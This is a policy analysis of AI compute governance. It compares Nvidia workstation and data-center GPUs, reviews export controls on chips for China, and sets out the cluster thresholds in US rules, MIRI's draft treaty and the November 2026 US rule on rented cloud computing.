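Workstation cards train large models more slowly than data center chips with the same total TPP, mainly because the links between the cards are slower. Twenty-six Pro 5500s, each with a TPP just under 4,800, match a server with eight H100s. When developers split a large model across chips, the chips have to combine their partial results at every layer of the model. With the usual method, each chip sends about the same amount of data however many chips share the work. The H100s send it over NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second and the cards over PCI Express at 128, so each exchange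 takes the cards about seven times as long. If the H100s spend 10 hours of a 100-hour job on these exchanges, the cards spend 70 hours on them and the same 90 hours on arithmetic, so the job takes 60 percent longer. This estimate is optimistic, because twenty-six cards don't normally fit in one server, and the network adapters that connect servers also plug into PCI Express slots, so they can't be faster than PCI Express.

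A developer has to split a model across several cards when training it takes more memory than one card has. Besides the weights, training stores corrections and running averages, which bring the total to about 16 bytes per weight in a common setup. At that rate, a Pro 5500, with 84 gigabytes, holds a model of at most 5 billion weights, and an RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes, at most 2 billion. One copy of a model with a trillion weights would need at least 190 Pro 5500s. The H100 has slightly less memory than the Pro 5500, but its fast links let eight H100s work almost like a single chip with 640 gigabytes.

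Memory bandwidth handicaps the Pro 5500 less in training than one might expect. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, explain that the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed helps determine which one holds a system back. The Pro 5500 has a slightly better ratio than the H100, since its memory is less than half as fast but its arithmetic is less than a third as fast.

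### Work that suits the cards

These figures make it plausible that the cards can train small models. A model that fits on one card doesn't have to be split, so the cards only have to combine their corrections once per batch. The Information reported that ByteDance and other companies had linked many Pro 5500s in early tests and found that the cards could pretrain small models. Pretraining is the first stage of training and takes the most computation. Korea JoongAng Daily's account doesn't give the number of cards or the size of the models. The timing also suggests caution. Reuters' sources expected the first samples only in December, the same month that The Information described the tests, so the companies can't have had many cards to link.

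In October Reuters' sources said that the buyers mainly wanted the cards to run finished models. The cards are better suited to this, although how well they do it depends on the stage of the work. A language model first processes the user's whole prompt, a stage called prefilling. It can process thousands of words at once, so the card uses each weight it fetches from memory for all of them, and its arithmetic speed determines how fast prefilling runs. The Pro 5500 has up to twice the TPP of the H20, so it should be faster at prefilling. The Financial Times also lists prefilling among the simpler tasks for which Chinese companies use Nvidia's cards.

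The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the card must fetch the weights again for each token. With 70 gigabytes of weights, a Pro 5500 can do this about 20 times a second, while the H20, which has faster memory, can do it 57 times. Operators use each fetch to serve many users at once, but the H20 keeps its advantage. Models too big for one card are again slowed by the links between cards.

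Chinese buyers were at first reluctant to buy these cards. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* reports that procurement staff found the 6000D "expensive for what it does" in 2025. The card also compares badly with the RTX 5090, even though the 5090 is banned. Reuters' sources say many buyers were still hoping at the time for permission to buy faster chips. By October 2026 Nvidia had discontinued the 6000D, and the card's market price in China had doubled.

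### Gamers, prices and China's own ban

Gamers now compete with AI companies for some of the same hardware. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware found it at only three resellers, for $7,199 or more. The Tom's Hardware article on the leaked video gives $8,500 as the lowest price for cards from Nvidia's partners. Gaming computers that include the card sometimes cost less than the card alone.

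Purchases for China are only part of the explanation. Nvidia has reportedly stopped making the RTX 5090 and probably uses the silicon for professional cards that earn more. The Pro 5500 has as many cores as the RTX 5090 and sells for more than five times that card's launch price. Exempting gaming cards from a rule spares gamers the paperwork, but if AI companies can't get data-center chips, they will still outbid gamers for whatever is left.

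China has restricted some of these cards too. On 15 May 2026 its customs service added the RTX 5090 D v2 to a list of banned goods, according to a document and two unnamed people cited by the Financial Times. According to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*, Nvidia made the card for Chinese gamers and 3D artists, but AI developers were also using it, and the government wanted AI companies to buy Chinese chips. Since then, exporting the card from the US to China has complied with US law, but importing it has broken Chinese law. The ban also shows that a rule on a single product is crude, since gamers lose the card along with AI companies because customs officers can't tell which buyer it is for.

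A more selective attempt seems to have failed. In September 2025 a Chinese regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing the 6000D and cancel their orders, according to unnamed sources cited in diena.lt's *Kinija imasi veiksmų prieš JAV technologijų gigantę*. A year later the 6000D was one of the three cards that made up most of the million reported by the Financial Times. Beijing may still refuse to let companies buy the Pro 5500 in bulk, Korea JoongAng Daily notes. This could limit deliveries more than any current American rule does.

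### Limits built into the card

The United States has already tried lower limits on memory and link speed. After the letters of April 2025 stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia turned to cards with GDDR7, the cheaper memory used in gaming cards. HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions* gives an expected price of $6,500 to $8,000 for the replacement, against $10,000 to $12,000 for the H20. The limits made the permitted hardware worse at generating answers and at large-scale training, but they didn't restrict the number of cards sold. TechRadar's *Nvidia will sell a special version of its most powerful GPU* reports that the market research firm TrendForce soon pointed out that Chinese companies could combine many weaker cards.

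None of the limits reported in 2025 covers the amount of memory, although memory separates today's gaming and workstation cards rather well. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, and the workstation cards in these reports have between 48 and 84. A cap of 40 gigabytes would allow gaming cards and restrict the Pro 5500. It would also affect engineers and film studios, whose 3D scenes fill the memory of the larger cards. Technicians who can move memory chips between boards may be able to get around the cap by adding memory to smaller cards. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider memory and interconnect measures too complex and variable to be the main trigger for a rule, but see a use for them in secondary checks.

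Another idea is to limit how many chips can work together. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer gives each chip a short list of partners it can exchange data with at full speed, and its connections to all other chips are slow. Owners could still run models or train small ones within a set. With eight Pro 5500s to a set, each set would have the power of about 2.4 H100s, and the 6 million cards in the reported plan would form 750,000 separate sets. Training a large model across them would send most of the traffic over the slow connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues include fixed sets among the mechanisms for an international pause on large training runs, but concede that such hardware changes are not ready for use.

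Fixed sets suit data-center chips better than gaming cards. NVLink connects one chip directly to another, so a chip could check which chip it is connected to. A gaming card exchanges data with the rest of the computer through an ordinary slot and can't easily distinguish a game's data from data sent by another card across the network. A designer could limit the data that leave through the slot, since a game's pictures leave through the display port, but professional rendering and scientific computing send their results through the slot too. Any limit would also have to be built into the processor itself, because the refitting workshops move the processor to a new board. Nvidia tried a milder restriction, removing support for multi-card setups from the RTX 5090 D, but manufacturers built training systems from it anyway, according to Morales.

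Al Ramiah and colleagues list three other controls that a chip could contain:

- A FLOP cap stops a chip, or a group of chips, after a set amount of computation.
- Offline licensing makes a chip stop working unless its owner regularly obtains a new license code.
- Model locking restricts which models a chip can run.

A FLOP cap on a single card is hard to set because developers can spread a training run over more cards. At a TPP of 4,800, a card performs at most 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 39 days at peak speed on 100,000 such cards, but less than four days on a million. A cap low enough to stop the larger group would soon disable the card of anyone who used its AI circuits heavily at home. Offline licensing avoids that problem, but millions of private owners would need continuing permission to use something they had bought. Licensing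 would be easier to justify for workstation cards that companies order by the thousand. None of these controls would affect cards already in use.

### Limits on quantity and use

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, argued in December 2025 that "aggregate computing power" would drive progress in AI more than the efficiency of each chip. His letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, opposed sales of the H200, but the argument applies even better to weaker cards bought in millions. The United States caps H200 shipments to China, and *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the think tank Center for a New American Security that the cap would allow about 900,000 chips. Three million Pro 5500s would have almost exactly the same total processing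 performance (TPP), and no such cap applies to them.

A similar cap on workstation cards looks feasible, because Nvidia knows how many it ships and three companies account for a large share of the orders. A national cap on gaming cards would hurt gamers, because AI companies would outbid them for the limited supply. A limit per customer would be fairer, since hardly any household needs more than two cards. But it would be hard to enforce, because gaming cards pass through distributors and shops, and each seller sees only its own sales. Even with H200s, the government depends on what buyers disclose. Jon Finer, a former deputy national security advisor, objected that the H200 rules would rely on Chinese buyers to tell the truth about their own customers, according to Telegraph India's *US lawmakers question Trump's decision to allow Nvidia to sell AI chips*.

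Contracts are the weakest of these remedies. Since 2017, Nvidia's license for its gaming-card software has prohibited use in data centers, except for blockchain processing. Servers full of refitted RTX 5090s suggest that some buyers ignore the clause. Only Nvidia can enforce it, and it does not cover workstation cards, which Nvidia promotes for use in server racks. A government could require sellers to include such a clause and punish sellers who knowingly supplied data centers. This might deter large distributors in the United States and allied countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few means of inspecting a server room in China.

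BIS could act more quickly by stating that, under its existing test, a card sold in server racks or in bulk to data-center operators counts as marketed for data centers. The Pro 5500 would then need a license for China, while a gamer buying a single card would be unaffected. But the guidance would have to define a bulk order, and some internet cafés and animation studios also buy cards by the hundred.

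## Limits on the cluster: how many connected chips count as one large machine

A limit on clusters adds chips together, so it can cover the bulk buyer whom a limit on single chips misses. It also needs more definitions, because the drafter has to specify which chips count, what makes two chips part of the same machine, what quantity to add up, and who must report the result. Since 2023, American officials and one research institute have produced four sets of answers, none of which is in force, with limits that range from 16 H100s to several hundred thousand.

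### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The owner had to report where the cluster was and how much computing power it had. The department could write its own definition. Until it did, the order's text in the Federal Register (2023) supplied one with three conditions:

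- The machines are in a single data center.
- Networking of over 100 gigabits per second connects them "transitively".
- Together they can in theory perform 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

"Transitively" means that machines linked through other machines count as connected. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the cluster even though no cable joins A and C. The required link speed is a hundred times that of a one-gigabit home line, which excludes homes and most offices.

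The third condition didn't specify a number format, and the choice of format changes the number of chips needed to meet it by a factor of two. At the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, reaching 10²⁰ takes about 101,000 chips. At its 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion, it takes about 50,500. The order also didn't rule out counting the nominal doubling for sparsity, which would have lowered the 8-bit figure to about 25,000.

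The order therefore left it unclear whether the largest known AI site in the world in August 2024 had to report. The site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's data. That put it over the limit at 8 bits but under it at 16 bits, assuming that its chips, like the H100, run half as fast at 16 bits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Its text in the Federal Register (2024) excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step of AI arithmetic, as two operations. It still didn't specify a bit length. BIS also dropped the single-data-center condition and raised the link-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. The higher threshold narrowed the rule, since a cluster with 200-gigabit links would have met the order's test but not the new one.

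Dropping the requirement that the chips be in a single building widened the definition. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned had identified that requirement as a weak point, because researchers were making progress in spreading training across several sites. He noted that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, used the same two numbers without the single-building requirement.

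The proposed duty was fairly light. An owner would email BIS every quarter about clusters it had or planned to have within six months, and answer any questions within 30 days. After its last reportable activity, it would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report. BIS defined "company" to include academic institutions and research centers, so universities were exempt only because their clusters were too small. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year, which is about two months of one person's time per company if there are 15.

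Even so, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the proposal's use of computing thresholds (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Quotas on shipments

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued a week before that revocation, also targeted "large clusters" of advanced chips, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). As an export rule, it counted shipments. An exporter knows how many chips it sends to a buyer but not how the buyer will connect them.

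Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes a license exception with a quota for each final recipient of 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) of advanced chips per calendar year. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the quota came to about 1,700 H100s. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* gives the rationale that such amounts "do not present significant national security risks". A university could have imported enough H100s in one year to build six of the 256-chip clusters used as an example earlier in this report.

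The second quota applied to countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the limit at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States. BIS expressed the allocations in TPP, and 50,000 H100s have a TPP of about 790 million.

TPP includes the bit length, so these quotas avoided the ambiguity of the 2023 order. But a shipment quota measures clusters only indirectly. The buyer's quota renewed every January, so one buyer could lawfully accumulate 5,100 H100s over three years and connect them all. The country quota did not distinguish between one large cluster and a thousand unconnected servers. Neither quota was tested. On 12 May 2025, three days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule,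 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*.

A draft US rule of early 2026 set tiers at 1,000 and 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the government withdrew it in March. A limit in units of a named product is easy for a seller to apply, but it's harder to convert to other chips because the result depends on the measure used. The B300 processor inside GB300 products equals 2.5 H100s by Epoch AI's 8-bit measure and 3.4 by TPP. The name is also ambiguous. Nvidia uses "GB300" for a module that carries two B300s as well, so both tiers would double if "chip" meant the module.

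### The treaty proposal and its 16 H100s

The lowest limit is 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,184 TPP. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. To make the ban enforceable, any cluster over the limit, called a "covered chip cluster", would have to be in a facility that the coalition monitors.

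Under the draft, chips form a "networked cluster" if they are "physically co-located", have more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between separate machines, or "are networked to perform workloads together". The bandwidth threshold is a quarter of the one in the 2023 order. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters wanted a threshold below the speed of AI hardware links but above that of almost any internet connection outside a data center.

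The co-location test covers more than its drafters seem to intend. It doesn't require the chips to be connected, and the draft's definition of AI chips includes GPUs and may extend to other hardware that owners can repurpose for AI. An internet café with 38 RTX 5090s in one room would exceed 253,184 TPP, and so would a shop with 106 PlayStation 5 Pros in its stockroom. Scher and colleagues leave the definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex. They say that no clear line separates AI chips from others, which is why they rely on total capacity. An exemption for unconnected consumer devices would exclude the café, but someone would then have to check that the devices stayed unconnected.

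### Why MIRI added a memory limit

The original definition was based only on computing speed. In April 2026 MIRI added a memory threshold, so a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, is now covered however slow its chips are.

The reason was that a developer might train one model on thousands of small groups of chips, each below the limit. The treaty already forbade this, since the groups would be networked to work together. But inspectors who found one group would see a permitted number of chips, and the owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI simulated such training and concluded that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of the training and require five times as many sites. Having more sites would also mean employing more technicians who might report the operation.

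A site's memory determines how large a model it can hold. At 16 bytes per weight, 1,280 gigabytes is enough to train a model with 80 billion weights. Without the memory cap, an owner could hold a larger model within the same speed limit by choosing chips with a lot of memory for their speed.

The amendment changes how many chips ordinary owners may keep outside monitoring, and the change is large for some chip types. The table gives the maximum number of each chip type under each of the two limits. The lower number applies.

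| Chip | Memory per chip | Allowed by TPP | Allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB version) | 80 GB | 50 | 16 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | 84 GB | at least 52 | 15 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 37 | 40 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | 128 | 106 |

The limit hardly affects gaming cards, but it cuts the allowance by more than two thirds for the workstation cards that Chinese companies have ordered by the million. It also cuts the allowance by two thirds for the A100, which came out in 2020 and may well still be in use at universities. The workstation result depends on which memory counts. The amended definition refers to "accelerator memory", which would include the memory on any graphics card, but MIRI's explanation of the change refers to "high-bandwidth memory", which gaming and workstation cards don't have.

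### The limits side by side

The next table lists all the limits in H100-equivalents, from highest to lowest. It includes the threshold in the US rule of November 2026 on rented computing power, and it counts each GB300 as one B300 processor.

| Limit | As written | Working | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft US rule of 2026, upper tier | 200,000 GB300s | × 2.5 or 3.4 | 500,000 or 680,000 |
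| Executive Order 14110 and 2024 proposal, at 16 bits | 10²⁰ operations per second | ÷ 989 trillion | 101,000 |
| The same, at 8 bits | 10²⁰ operations per second | ÷ 1,979 trillion | 50,500 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, per country | 50,000 advanced GPUs | counted as H100s | 50,000 |
| Draft US rule of 2026, lower tier | 1,000 GB300s | × 2.5 or 3.4 | 2,500 or 3,400 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, per buyer per year | 26.9 million TPP | ÷ 15,832 | 1,700 |
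| US rule of November 2026 | 12 million TPP | ÷ 15,832 | 760 |
| MIRI's treaty | 253,184 TPP | ÷ 15,824 | 16 |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 1,700 H100s cost $53 million and 101,000 cost $3.2 billion. The 2023 order therefore applied to no university and almost no companies.

The limit also missed some very capable machines. A cluster of 40,000 H100s is below the limit in either number format, but could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 29 days at peak 16-bit speed. The order separately required developers to report runs of that size, so the government would probably have heard about it. But a register of clusters is most useful when a developer doesn't report its runs, and this cluster wouldn't have been on it.

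A limit of roughly 1,000 to 3,000 H100-equivalents would cover large training clusters and leave out most university clusters. It would also cover some national research centers, cloud companies and mid-sized AI firms. A regulator can use tiers to impose a light duty, such as a quarterly email, on clusters above the lower limit and a heavy one, such as getting a permit to operate, on those above the higher limit.

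### What a limit of 16 means for small owners

MIRI's limit is generous for households. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so reaching the limit would take 48 to 160 home computers. Scher and colleagues would also have governments monitor chip sales, but only sales above one H100-equivalent. The sale of a single RTX 5090, which counts as 0.42, would fall below that threshold.

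The limit would also cover laboratories and small companies. Scher and colleagues list three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building as an example of a covered cluster. With newer chips, a single server would be covered, since eight Nvidia B200s have a TPP of about 288,000. The 256-chip university cluster is 16 times the limit.

The owner of a covered cluster would face these requirements:

- A government register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. Each government would send its register to the coalition within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days.
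- The coalition would have to approve any move of the chips, with 14 days' notice.
- Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell the parts without permission.
- Small clusters might have to move into a larger monitored data center, where their owners would use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues don't consider the move "overly onerous", because customers of cloud companies already work this way. They are probably right about many laboratories, but their argument is less convincing for a hospital that bought its own servers to keep patient records in the building.

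The burden might be temporary. If chips could securely report their own use, inspectors wouldn't need them in one place. Scher and colleagues think the mechanisms for this would take two to five years to develop. They also consider a staged start, in which sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 10 days to comply, those above 10,000 would have another 30 days, and smaller sites would follow later. They worry that governments could use the extra time to hide chips.

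### The case for such a low limit

The number 16 follows mainly from the treaty's limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that run at half their peak speed. Sixteen H100s then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in 7.3 days. An unmonitored owner would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins, but only six months with 64 H100s.

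So the disagreement over the 16-chip limit is largely about the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold. If the ban began at 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the same two-year reasoning would allow about 1,600 H100s, close to what the AI Diffusion Rule let one buyer import in a year. One can reasonably argue for the higher threshold, since developers have already trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴, without a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues answer that they want a margin because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms and data make models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable every year.

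They did not set the limit lower because they think smaller sites are harder to find. In their view, sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They expect even a limit of 16 chips to be challenging to enforce, though they say a limit of 8 might become necessary.

The low limit also depends on restricting research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, work that now takes 16 H100s would take only 0.6 of an H100 after three years and 0.2 after four, which is less than half of one RTX 5090. Monitoring would then have to extend to home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable". They propose banning the research that produces the improvement,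 so their exemption for gamers would last only as long as the ban works.

### Cost, privacy and concentration of power

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up useful AI capabilities and end the American lead in AI. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies these losses, and that people could keep using existing models. Owners would keep their chips, and the Constitution would require the US government to pay compensation for any property it took. The argument is strong for readers who accept a risk of that size. But someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times lower, or that limiting the largest clusters would remove most of it, has little reason to burden a laboratory that has only 24 chips.

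They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, inspectors could examine the code and the data, which might include medical or banking records. The draft requires a log of their access, lets them review the material on site and forbids them to remove storage devices. These rules make it harder to copy data, but a government official would still see it. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so the smallest projects would avoid inspection.

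The objection about power is harder to answer. The treaty would gather most AI chips into monitored facilities, and American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve every medium-sized training run in writing. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse this system, but they see a greater danger in the alternative, where perhaps one to ten people at a private company control a superintelligent AI. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison supports close control of the largest clusters, where a company might build such an AI, but it supports control of a 24-chip laboratory only if many small clusters could be used together to build one.

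## Limits on rented computing power: the US rule of November 2026

Import quotas and cluster registers apply to companies that buy or own chips, but a developer can train a model on chips rented from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centers and sells their capacity by the hour. The developer sends its code and data over the internet and downloads the finished weights, while the chips stay where they are. If a Chinese company can't import H100s but can rent them in Malaysia, the import ban adds little to its costs beyond the provider's profit margin.

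### The gap before November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) helped create this gap. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that its export regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

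In October 2023 BIS began to require a license for advanced chips going to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. The rule didn't specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. National Law Review (2026) reports that demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. Smugglers probably moved some of those chips on to China, so the import figures don't measure how many served rental customers.

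Congress considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given BIS explicit power over cloud computing. It had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November 2026.

### When a shipment needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. (It uses "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence throughout, because an executive order requires the term.) The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Under this section, an exporter needs a license when all of the following hold:

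- The goods are chips in entry 3A090, other than high-bandwidth memory, or computers that contain such chips. Related software and technology count too.
- They are going to a data center anywhere outside the United States, including one in an allied country.
- The data center provides, or will provide, computing power to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.
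- That computing power exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' total processing performance, at one data center or across "linked data centers".
- The exporter has "knowledge" of all this, which in export law includes being aware of a high probability.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran, while National Law Review counts 22. Whether a customer is restricted depends on its parent company's country, not the location of its own office, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is restricted, while a Chinese subsidiary of a German company is not, at least under this section.

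BIS will judge applications case by case, and no license exceptions are available. Export law usually doesn't count American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign product, but under this rule a foreign server maker who knows of the prohibited use can't rely on that allowance.

At a TPP of 15,832 each, 757 H100s total 11,984,824, and one more brings the total to 12,000,656. Nvidia also sells the GB200 as a rack, a cabinet holding 72 B200 chips. Four racks have an aggregate TPP of about 10.4 million, and five have 13 million. The figures below for data-center chips are National Law Review's estimates, because BIS did not express its limit in terms of hardware. The figure for the gaming card is calculated from its TPP.

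| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 6,704 | 1,790 |

The limit is stricter for the newest chips because their TPP is based on their 4-bit speed, while developers mostly train at 8 or 16 bits. A restricted customer may rent up to 222 B300s, which equal only about 555 H100s by Epoch AI's 8-bit measure.

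### Rentals that need no license

With 757 H100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed, a restricted customer could still complete 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, roughly the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than eight years. The customer could instead serve the public with 47 copies of a trillion-weight model stored at 8 bits, using sixteen chips per copy. Renting the chips would cost about $12 million a year at the price of $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim assumed in 2024.

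Aggregate TPP measures speed, so the limit does not cap total computation. A company that rents 757 H100s for a year stays within the limit, while one that rents 2,000 for a weekend exceeds it, even though the weekend rental provides far less computation. This makes sense if the aim is to stop frontier training, but it is less effective against developers willing to train more slowly.

The 256-chip university cluster from earlier sections has about a third of the permitted capacity, so a university in a restricted country could rent its equivalent. The rules are stricter on renting gaming hardware than on exporting it. A Chinese cloud-gaming company, which renders players' games on remote servers, would cross the limit by renting 1,790 RTX 5090s abroad, and the license exceptions that can apply to exports of that card don't apply to rentals. But the RTX Pro 5500 is outside 3A090, so it apparently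 doesn't count towards aggregate TPP. If so, a Chinese company could rent any number of them.

The rule also doesn't cover rented chips inside the United States. According to National Law Review, a chip installed in Virginia has not been exported, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. A Chinese company may therefore need no license under this rule to rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia, while its provider would need one to offer the same service in Malaysia. US authorities can at least subpoena the American provider easily. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report large training runs by them, but it left office without issuing a final rule.

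BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos a user sees. It considers them a smaller threat to national security. Holland & Knight quote the condition that such a system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products, services or content. A program that also writes product descriptions or generates pictures doesn't qualify. Someone must also file a report with BIS naming the customer and the aggregate TPP.

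The exemption could be large, because shopping and video companies run recommenders for hundreds of millions of people. It is hard to police, since the same chips can train a language model. Its legal basis is also uncertain. Katten notes that the rule's preamble lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days before they need a license, which conflicts with the exemption in the rule's text.

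### The test of who uses more than half of a site

BIS also announced a new reading of the 2023 rule, under which a chip is exported "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company buys it directly or indirectly, or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data center. A company is the primary user if it accounts for more than 50 percent of the site's total computing power. The test has no stated minimum size, so it can apply to a site far below 12 million TPP. The table compares the two tests for a single restricted customer.

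| H100s the customer rents | H100s at the site | Above 12 million TPP? | More than half the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1,000 | no | yes |
| 700 | 10,000 | no | no |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | yes | no |
| 6,000 | 10,000 | yes | yes |

A customer's share of a site is a poor measure of danger because it depends on how much the provider has rented to everyone else. The first customer in the table has less computing power than the second, but only the first causes a problem under the test. The test makes more sense as a way to detect a data center built abroad for one Chinese client.

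BIS claims that the 2023 rule has always had this meaning, and it wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". That seems fair, because a provider who relied on the advice published in 2009 and 2014 could not have found a 50 percent test in it. Katten recommends that companies talk to a lawyer before reporting themselves.

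### What a seller must find out

A chip seller usually knows which data center is buying, but to apply the new limit it also has to know who rents the chips. BIS expects exporters to obtain information on the data center's know-your-customer checks and to be able to produce it. These checks must cover whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. Holland & Knight reads this as broader than the usual search for an ultimate parent, because a company can control another without owning most of it.

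If the data center declines to answer or cannot, BIS treats that as a red flag and presumes that the exporter has knowledge of the prohibited use. The exporter must resolve the matter before shipping. This is probably the strongest part of the rule, because a seller who knows nothing commits no offence and would otherwise profit from asking few questions. The presumption does little about false answers that look plausible.

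The checks extend past the data center's direct customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the preamble covers customers outside the restricted countries who train models for a restricted company, take part in the training, or provide models to it. A Singapore startup that rents 1,000 H100s and sells its chatbot to a Chinese bank might be covered because it provides a model to the bank. It is unclear how much of the startup's cluster would then count as computing power provided "for" the bank.

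The duties also continue after delivery. If a data center later starts serving restricted customers above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs authorization, even though no chip has moved. Whoever has the hardware at that point must get the authorization, including an operator who took no part in the import. Suppliers who ship without a license must tell recipients about this requirement. BIS has few direct ways to punish a foreign operator, but it can block the operator's next order of chips, which matters to anyone who competes on having the latest models.

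Operators that already served restricted customers on a significant scale must obtain a license, not just apply for one, within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face "future export restrictions". The law firms note that BIS doesn't expressly define "significant" for this provision, although it appears to mean the 12 million TPP limit. Legal 500 adds that nobody yet knows what happens to a data center that has applied but received no decision by the deadline.

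### What a cloud provider can see

Egan and Heim (2023) recommended customer checks of this kind before BIS adopted them, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which took the idea from banking. They argued that control over rented computing power can be more precise than control over chip sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while a seller can't take back a chip.

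Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, described a wider role for cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would secure their systems against theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce the rules by refusing service. The authors argued that providers can learn how much computation a customer uses, and for what type of work, largely from information they already have and without reading confidential data.

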